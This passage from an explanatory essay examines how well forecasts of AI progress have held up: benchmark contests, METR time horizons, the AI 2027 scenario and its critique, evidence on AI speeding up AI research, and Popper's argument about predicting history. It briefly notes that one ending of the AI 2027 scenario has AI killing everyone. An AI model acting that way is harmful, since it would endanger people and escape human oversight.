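| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent | 86 percent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent | 77 percent |

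This is the best record in any of the contests. Of the 684 ranges people gave for these benchmarks, 81 percent contained the result, almost exactly as many as should have. But there were only five results, and fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 percent after publishing its analysis, so the last figure in that row may refer to the earlier result.

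The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40 percent, was almost perfect because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Before o3, the median was about 30 percent below the eventual result. After o3 raised the best reported score from 2 percent to 24 percent, the median was about 10 percent too high.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and government who make new forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, says in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that LEAP also has 60 superforecasters.

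In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. There were only 15 problems, and one reader calculated that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the previous leading models had each solved one. The median forecasts were equivalent to about two solved problems in 2026 and five in 2030. A score based on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the 2026 forecast was probably too low, but it is unclear by how much.

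*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives an even higher figure for the end of 2025, 53 percent. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, had predicted 23 percent for the end of 2026. On FrontierMath, he predicted 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, and most other panellists predicted lower scores. The best FrontierMath score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

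The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which the panel forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon. When the survey began on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the general public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

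Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is one doubling every seven months, the same rate as METR's original long-run trend. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, the time horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, compared with Todd's forecast of 6 hours.

The experts' longer forecast implies a sharp slowdown. They gave even odds that the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on chips or money, but they cannot have been extending any single exponential trend.

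### Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra, who now works at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. She expected the longest 50 percent horizon on METR's software tasks to be 24 hours at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

She had started from the long-run trend and added a few hours in case growth had sped up. Two weeks later, METR published its revised data. The table projects time horizons from Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026, using the old doubling time and the two newer ones.

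| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 20 hours |
| 131 days | 44 hours |
| 89 days | 121 hours |

Cotra's median was close to the slowest of these, about a tenth of the way to the fastest on a logarithmic scale. The middle one was above her 80th percentile.

By 5 March she had withdrawn the forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12. That measurement had a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could not justify such a large change by itself, but she had other evidence. The model had completed, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) from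 very precise specifications.

She also suspected that long tasks might soon stop being much harder than medium ones. A month of software work usually consists of shorter jobs that different people could do, so agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size. She thought this probably would not work completely, because dividing up a large project requires understanding the whole.

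If GPT-6 Astra can do about a week's work, as reports suggest, the horizon was around 40 hours in September. That is well above Cotra's January median for the end of the year and at the edge of her range, with more than three months left. It is also well below the 100 hours in her revised forecast, which may prove too high. Cotra warned in March that METR might not be able to build long enough tasks to measure the horizon at the end of the year, in which case nobody will be able to check either forecast properly.

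### Straight lines on a bounded scale

Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Many people would equate it with a rise from 10 to 12 percent.

Doubling works as a rule only for low scores, since a score of 60 percent cannot double. The log-odds of a score *p*,

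ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

are a better scale, because they have no floor or ceiling. Suppose a model scores 5 percent and its log-odds rise by 1 every quarter.

| Quarter | Steady gain in log-odds | Straight line through the first two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 | 13 percent | 13 percent |
| 2 | 28 percent | 20 percent |
| 3 | 51 percent | 28 percent |
| 4 | 74 percent | 35 percent |
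| 5 | 89 percent | 43 percent |

A small gain in log-odds raises a score of *p* by about *p* × (1 − *p*) times that gain. The same gain is worth about five times as many points at 50 percent as at 5 percent, so scores seem to speed up as they approach 50 percent even when underlying progress is steady. Near the top, extending recent gains in a straight line produces forecasts that are too high. A line through the third and fourth quarters gives 97 percent for the fifth, which is 8 points too high. Some forecasters made a similar mistake on SWE-bench Verified when the score was already 72 percent. They argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, but the score had already passed the steepest point, at 50 percent.

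The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro looks like a straight line, rising about 7 points in the first year and 5 points a year after that. The Hypermind forecasts for MATH curved upward instead, from 6.9 percent in 2021 to 12.7, 21, 31 and 52 percent over the next four years, a fairly steady gain of 0.5 to 0.9 in log-odds each year. Those forecasters had allowed for an S-shaped curve but underestimated the speed. The actual log-odds rose by 2.6 in the first year alone.

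The larger error in Todd's FrontierMath forecast was also the speed of improvement. Todd predicted a rise from 32 percent at the end of 2026 to 97 percent in 2030, a gain of about 1.1 in log-odds per year. The actual score rose from 40 percent to 94 percent in nine months, a gain of 3.2 in log-odds.

### Halfway between two trends

Todd's other explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate. He often chose a number halfway between what the two rates implied, and then the faster trend continued.

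Suppose a time horizon will double either every seven months or every four. After one year it will have grown by a factor of 3.3 or 8.0, with a midpoint of 5.1 on a logarithmic scale. After two years the factors are 11 and 64, with a midpoint of 26. The midpoint is a reasonable single guess because it limits the worst possible error, but neither trend would produce it. If the faster trend continues, the midpoint is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and 2.4 after two.

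A forecaster with no way of choosing between the trends should therefore give a range that includes both. Cotra's range for 2026 did not, since the fastest of METR's rates gave a figure three times her 80th percentile. Todd's range for the 80 percent horizon, about 5 to 9 hours, was centred on the faster trend. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for both of his mistakes. He says his later forecasts were more accurate, but few of them have been settled.

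### Predictions that were too optimistic

Some well-known predictions about AI have failed in the opposite direction. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent ones. Five are settled, and it counts four of those as misses, though in nearly every case the grading depends on the prediction's exact wording.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger judges this by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It had not, and the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024. Following Hinton's advice would have worsened a shortage. But Hinton was forecasting how well AI would perform, which the number of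 radiologists doesn't measure, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

Self-driving cars are another example. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He expected to get there by upgrading the software in Tesla's cars, not by suddenly expanding its factories. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small number of cars in one city and an employee riding in each. A car that handles almost every situation is impressive in a demonstration, but a company cannot remove the driver until failures are extremely rare.

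Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. The Ledger counts this as a miss. The date was clearly too early for software as a whole, but he did not say whose code he meant, and an AI company will reach 90 percent long before the average employer does.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger calls this a plain miss, which is somewhat harsh given his hedge. He also gave no probability, which makes the prediction hard to learn from. The Ledger is too generous with its one success, crediting Yudkowsky with predicting an olympiad gold medal by 2025 when he had said only that the chance was at least 16 percent.

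Todd thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic overall. He suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. That rule fits the last year and a half better than it fits radiology or self-driving cars, and an error of up to a factor of three is large for anyone making plans.

### Test scores and effects on the world

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has proved correct, which makes it more puzzling that growth and job losses have not yet appeared.

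Forecasts of economic effects have sometimes been too low. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of respondents' 80 percent confidence ranges contained the actual figure. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the error. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

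By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. On this question, 73 percent of the respondents' ranges contained the result. Participants in the 2022 tournament also greatly overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

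Todd and most of the forecasters he compares himself with correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI spread through daily work a little faster than they expected. Most predicted that it would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent.

The accuracy of the forecasts about jobs may not show much skill. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening each year. It will take 50 years to occur on average, and until then a forecaster who says 0 percent will have a better record than one who says 2 percent. Similarly, people who predict that AI will not change employment this year will look accurate until a year when it does.

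Judging by the ranges, test scores were easier to predict in 2025 than wider effects such as revenue and public concern, but the comparison rests on five scores and two other outcomes. Part of the difference is that scores cannot exceed 100 percent. A forecaster who starts from a score of 72 percent can be at most 28 points too low, while revenue has no ceiling. Revenue and public concern also depend on what customers, rival companies and voters decide, and forecasters have much less consistent data on them than on benchmarks.

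### Which forecasts get reviewed

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, while the Ledger finds that four out of five settled predictions were too optimistic. Both can be right because they cover different predictions. The Ledger seeks out the most attention-grabbing claims, which are rarely cautious. Todd's comparison consists largely of benchmarks and revenue, the measures that rose fastest.

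Contests are also selective, because their organizers usually pick benchmarks on which models do badly. A nearly solved test would make a dull question. The MATH score started at 6.9 percent, so it could surprise people far more by rising than by standing still. Results also depend on who is forecasting. Sempere notes that his own group, Samotsvety, was fairly bullish about AI while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were more bearish, although both groups had good records on other subjects. Views about the distant future mattered less in the AI Digest survey, where people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later.

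The wording of a question can also affect the answers. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes a question that asked the panel to choose among scenarios of AI progress. Even the slowest scenario seemed to include faster progress in household robots than an optimistic Wall Street analyst expected. Panellists who expected even slower progress had no scenario that matched their view, so their answers may make them look more optimistic than they were.

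Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Correcting for that bias would have made their forecasts of MATH scores a year later even less accurate.

Reviews that come out before the deadline have a bias of their own. The best score so far can only rise, so a forecast for December that a model passes in April is already certain to be too low. A forecast that is too high cannot fail until December. Todd wrote in October and Cotra in March about forecasts for the end of 2026, and both were therefore bound to find the low ones first. (Todd did flag his revenue forecast of $225 billion as one that might prove too high.)

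Excitement about new results can also affect how forecasters grade their predictions. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra recalls predicting that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When she heard that they had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that her forecast had clearly failed. When she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

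## AI 2027: forecasting growth that speeds itself up

Forecasters of AI test scores mostly went wrong by expecting progress to continue at its old pace. Forecasting is harder for anyone who expects AI systems to help build their successors, because the pace should then keep rising. The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

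In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. By March 2027 the agents can do all of its programming, and AI systems far more capable than people follow by the end of the year. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used to work at OpenAI and made a similar forecast in 2021. It covered the next five years of AI, and he got most of it right, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander. Some events happened earlier than he predicted. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

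### From 15-minute tasks to an automated coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained the scenario's date. They forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can. The company must also be able to use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

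AI 2027's simpler forecasting method starts from METR's time horizons at 80 percent success. The longest was then 15 minutes, and the forecasters used a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and faster recent ones. They also estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, while Lifland chose ten years because he thought real work was much harder than METR's tasks. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

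Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes about 10 doublings, and going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16, at 2,000 working hours a year. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take as long as the last, 45 percent that each would take 10 percent less time, and 10 percent that each would take 10 percent more. Jurkovic gave these cases 50, 40 and 10 percent. The table gives the time from March 2025 to each threshold, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

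| Each later doubling takes | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less time | 29 months | 37 months |
| The same time | 45 months | 73 months |
| 10 percent more time | 71 months | 168 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added the feedback from AI to AI research. They measured progress in months at the pace of 2024. At the start of the simulation, research on algorithms runs at about 1.1 times its 2024 speed. This speed, *V*, rises as AI systems get closer to the superhuman coder, and Lifland's median estimate was that it would end at 8.5. Growth in compute counts for half of all progress and does not speed up, so each calendar month brings

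(*V* + 1)/2

months of progress. When *V* is 8.5, AI improves 4.75 times as fast as in 2024. The feedback therefore also bends the "exponential" version of the forecast upwards.

A fast coder does not automatically make research fast, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the first superhuman coder would choose experiments at least as well as the median researcher at a leading company, although their definition of a superhuman coder does not require this.

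AI 2027's preferred method is more complicated. It starts with the date when AI systems match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. For example, real projects have enormous codebases, and nobody supplies a test of whether the work is right.

Lifland's median was 2027 with one method and 2028 with the other, while Jurkovic's was 2027 with both. After allowing for everything the models left out, Lifland gave a median of 2030, Jurkovic 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch 2033. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from 2026 to some time after 2050. The scenario was therefore faster than its own forecasters' central estimates, and they presented 2027 as a plausible year.

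### A curve that reaches infinity

If the first doubling takes *t*₁ months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

*t*₁ × (1 − *d*^*n*)/(1 − *d*) months.

Suppose the first takes six months.

| Each later doubling takes | 2 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less time | 11.4 months | 25 months | 39 months |
| The same time | 12 months | 30 months | 60 months |
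| 10 percent more time | 12.6 months | 37 months | 96 months |

After one year the three curves have grown by factors of 4.3, 4.0 and 3.8. No one could tell them apart with METR's data, since the top of the confidence interval for a single model can be more than twice the estimate. Yet the dates at which they reach the tenth doubling span almost five years, so here the near term is clearer than the long run, contrary to the usual view.

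When *d* is below 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into *t*₁/(1 − *d*), which is 60 months in this example. A horizon that starts at one hour would pass 100,000 years of full-time work in month 57. Nothing real can grow without limit in a finite time, so the curve has to fail before month 60, but we can't tell from the equation when.

The limit also depends heavily on *d*. It is 60 months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, 75 months if 8 percent less, and 120 months if 5 percent less.

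### The critique

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) pointed out that with Lifland and Jurkovic's figures, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. An AI system could begin with a horizon of a nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and the date would hardly change. When a Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the median was still 2035.

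Lifland and Jurkovic had also kept the figure at 10 percent in every run of the simulation, although few other numbers affected the date as much. They gave several reasons for expecting doublings to get shorter. One was that people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. But titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples. There are plenty of tutorials for short tasks, but a year-long project takes experience that nobody has written down. Another reason was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. But titotal thought this counted against shorter doublings, because it would make progress look faster than it really was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

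To show how little the data constrained forecasts, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

For the preferred method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores, with a ceiling they had guessed. The simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement, though Lifland said the fit had informed those choices. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data as well, the curve showed RE-Bench scores already close to their maximum. Neither curve deserves much trust, because early data cannot show where the ceiling is.

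Running the simulation backwards revealed an outright error. The simulation implied that AI was improving 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated the benefit of AI tools over that period at 3 to 30 percent. This happened because the code miscalculated the values of *V* between the start and the end. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, *V* should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06, so overall progress at that point was twice the 2024 pace instead of 1.4 times.

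### Why the authors kept the curve

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges the coding error, which had moved the median by about nine months. Under the simpler method, all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

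AI 2027 still allows for each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the last, and says it should have given this a probability of more than 45 percent. Its main argument, which METR's researchers had also made, is that an AI system that can do everything expert programmers can do, on tasks of any length, has an infinite time horizon by definition. If developers ever build one, the horizon must go from a finite number to infinity in a finite time, which exponential growth cannot do.

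A reader of AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist, objected there that the group required too much of a superhuman AI system. The physicist argued that such a system needs only a horizon longer than anything one person could do in a lifetime. A forty-year career is about 18 doublings from 15 minutes, which exponential growth can easily reach. The group's answer depends on defining a task's length as the time a person needs for it, so a system that beats people at tasks of every length has no upper limit on its horizon.

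Even if the definition is right, the argument shows only that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before the end. The group considers this possible but unlikely, because planning and noticing mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, and these skills carry over between long tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a concrete version of this mechanism, and argues that the 50 percent horizon is already growing faster than exponentially on well-specified software projects. On these projects, agents can write their own tests and keep trying, so a mistake rarely ruins the whole job.

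The AI Futures Project responds to the nanosecond problem by arguing that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, since the time a doubling takes should depend on how capable AI systems already are. By this rule, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling, rather than 4.5 months. This fixes the logic, but the forecast is still sensitive to *d*. When Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of longer tasks from his own programming experience, he got a *d* of 0.93 for tasks of hours to weeks and 0.7 for tasks of weeks to years. The group settled on a median of 0.92 for its next model, and that change alone moves the infinity point from 45 months to 56.

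Titotal and Lifland also disagree about what such a model is for. Titotal thinks people should not base major decisions on a model without strong theory or a good fit to past data, and should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people cannot avoid betting on a date. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is already assuming something about AI, and Lifland would rather state the assumption as a number that others can attack. The critique supports him to some extent, since the coding error could be found only because the forecast had been written out as a model.

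### Grading the first year

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, far below the scenario's 85 percent. The race between companies was closer than in the scenario, where OpenBrain leads by three to nine months. The group thought the real leader was at most two months ahead.

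The grade for time horizons depended on which curve the group compared progress with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, and Lifland had confirmed to titotal that it did not come from the model.

The lowest grade, 17 percent, was for how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. One author explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate for early 2025, which moved the starting point. METR had meanwhile run a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

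At 65 percent of the forecast pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32, so the events forecast for 2027 would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The group moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in compute and staff to slow. By August 2026, it put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the forecast.

Stretching the calendar this way is right if the first doubling took longer than forecast but later doublings still shorten at the forecast rate. An error in *d* would barely affect the first year's grade. In the six-month example, if each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last rather than 10, two doublings take 11.7 months instead of 11.4, for a grade of 97 percent. But ten doublings would take 48 months instead of 39, and the infinity point would come five years later.

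### How strong the feedback has to be

AI can speed up research without making progress accelerate, because the remaining discoveries may become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, examines this with a series of simple models, and METR (2026), where two of the co-authors work, explains that the purpose is to find out whether to expect an acceleration. (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, which then do the same.)

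Suppose each doubling of capability makes research *s* times as fast, while the next doubling needs *h* times as much research. The next doubling then takes *d* = *h*/*s* times as long, so doublings get shorter only if *s* is greater than *h*. If each doubling needs 20 percent more research than the last, AI has to make research a third faster every time for doubling times to shrink by 10 percent. Over ten doublings, that compounds to an 18-fold increase in research speed. If research gets only 10 percent faster each time, each doubling takes 9 percent longer than the one before, even though AI is still speeding up research.

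Most of the evidence on *s* comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets out of a chatbot to letting agents write and edit whole files. The company says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people supervised that work and the company used its own models to do the rating. It found no sustained doubling of its pace at that time.

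Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 by late August. The chart measures spending on agents, not how much they help. The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure that either, because researchers also spend time choosing experiments and waiting for results. If waiting takes a quarter of their time, even instant programming can make research at most four times as fast.

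METR tested the feedback more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Each further 1 percent speedup took about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,500, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from a record set in March 2026, and they made only small contributions. Training was already highly optimized by then, so further gains were hard to find.

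### What METR measured inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence so far is METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, for which researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

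METR's overall range, which allows for more than statistical error, was 1.3 to 3. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Finishing one job faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

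The result depends on models that outsiders have not seen. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Epoch's index of the best public models has risen at a roughly constant rate since 2024, so the acceleration is either recent, specific to Anthropic, or partly a product of how Anthropic measures itself.

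Outsiders cannot choose between these because of Anthropic's redactions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

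In AI 2027, AI makes research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figure is also 1.9, but it covers all AI progress, including progress from compute, so the two can't be compared directly. If AI caused 80 percent of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration, it alone made progress 1.72 times as fast. AI 2027 assumes that half of progress comes from compute. On that assumption, AI made research on algorithms about 2.4 times as fast, a larger speedup than in the scenario. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 converts to a range of 1.5 to 4.2, so the actual speedup could also be smaller than the scenario's.

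Measured time horizons suggest slower progress than the scenario. In a typical simulation that matches the scenario's timing, the 80 percent horizon is about three working weeks at the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, which is more than five doublings short of that. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would double only two more times by December.

### How the dates moved

The forecasters' medians first moved later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025, and in January HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Three months later, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder, a lower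 bar than a superhuman coder, as AI that the leading company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to keep its human programmers instead. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

The largest change followed METR's report. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research as a whole, moved from about 2030 to 2027 in the group's November update, which TheZvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

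| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Lifland | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Lifland therefore now expects the harder milestone several years earlier than he had expected the easier one. The group judged that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given such a speed-up about a 4 percent chance.

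TheZvi drew a weaker conclusion from the same report. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and objects that people who had followed the companies' own statements should have changed their minds months earlier. He also warns that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically. For example, if the pace rises over the next year by the same factor as it did over the last, it will reach 1.7 times the old rate at the bottom of METR's range and 9 times at the top.

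## Is such forecasting impossible in principle?

A single METR report moved Lifland's median date by several years. A swing that large raises the question of whether better data could make such forecasts reliable, or whether something about AI progress prevents it.

"Impossible" can mean that nobody can be certain of the outcome, or that nobody can be precise, so that a forecaster can give a range of years but not a month. It can also mean that nobody can even assign probabilities, because the evidence gives no reason to prefer one forecast to another. Only this last kind of impossibility would make forecasting pointless, since almost every useful forecast lacks certainty and many lack precision.

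### Popper and future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. The argument's premises are that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, that there can be no historical science comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

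The argument depends mostly on the premise about knowledge. Popper found this premise convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. He accepted that this was not a proof, but in *The Open Universe* (1982) he published what he considered one, arguing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

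New ways of building AI are discoveries, so the argument applies to them. In 2020 nobody could have explained in detail how o3 would work without inventing much of it. But a person can forecast that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano both put a probability on an AI winning an olympiad gold medal, though neither had a design for a system that could do it.

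Even a forecast that somebody will solve a problem can depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a general method of telling whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. By 1970 mathematicians had proved that no such method exists, so any forecast of when it would be found was wrong. It is safer to forecast that machines will gain abilities people already have, since human brains show that physics allows them. Some forecasters therefore think the eventual arrival of such machines is easy to predict, though this reasoning doesn't tell them when it will happen.

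Popper said that he had refuted the possibility of predicting historical developments only to the extent that growing knowledge may influence them. He had no objection to testing an economic theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. Some readers have taken him to rule out more than this. Routledge, Popper's publisher, quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan, who wrote that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

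The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* distinguishes conditional from unconditional predictions. Most predictions in science are conditional: if X happens, Y will follow. Astronomers can also predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and modern society has none of these properties.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was conditional in this sense, because it gave the loss that would result from training a certain kind of model with a certain amount of compute. The method stayed fixed during the run and little from outside could interfere, so the run was roughly as isolated as Popper required. A forecast of the year in which AI will match people doesn't meet that requirement, because the year also depends on what companies will spend and what researchers will find.

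Popper also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so he thought trends could not justify unconditional predictions, though he agreed that watching them was useful in practice. He was right that trends guarantee nothing, but the hindcasts of technology costs show that a trend can support a forecast with a measurable margin of error. Popper's argument therefore rules out certainty about the course of AI and detailed descriptions of future discoveries, but it does not rule out estimating the probability that somebody will make those discoveries.

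### Testing "whether" against "how"

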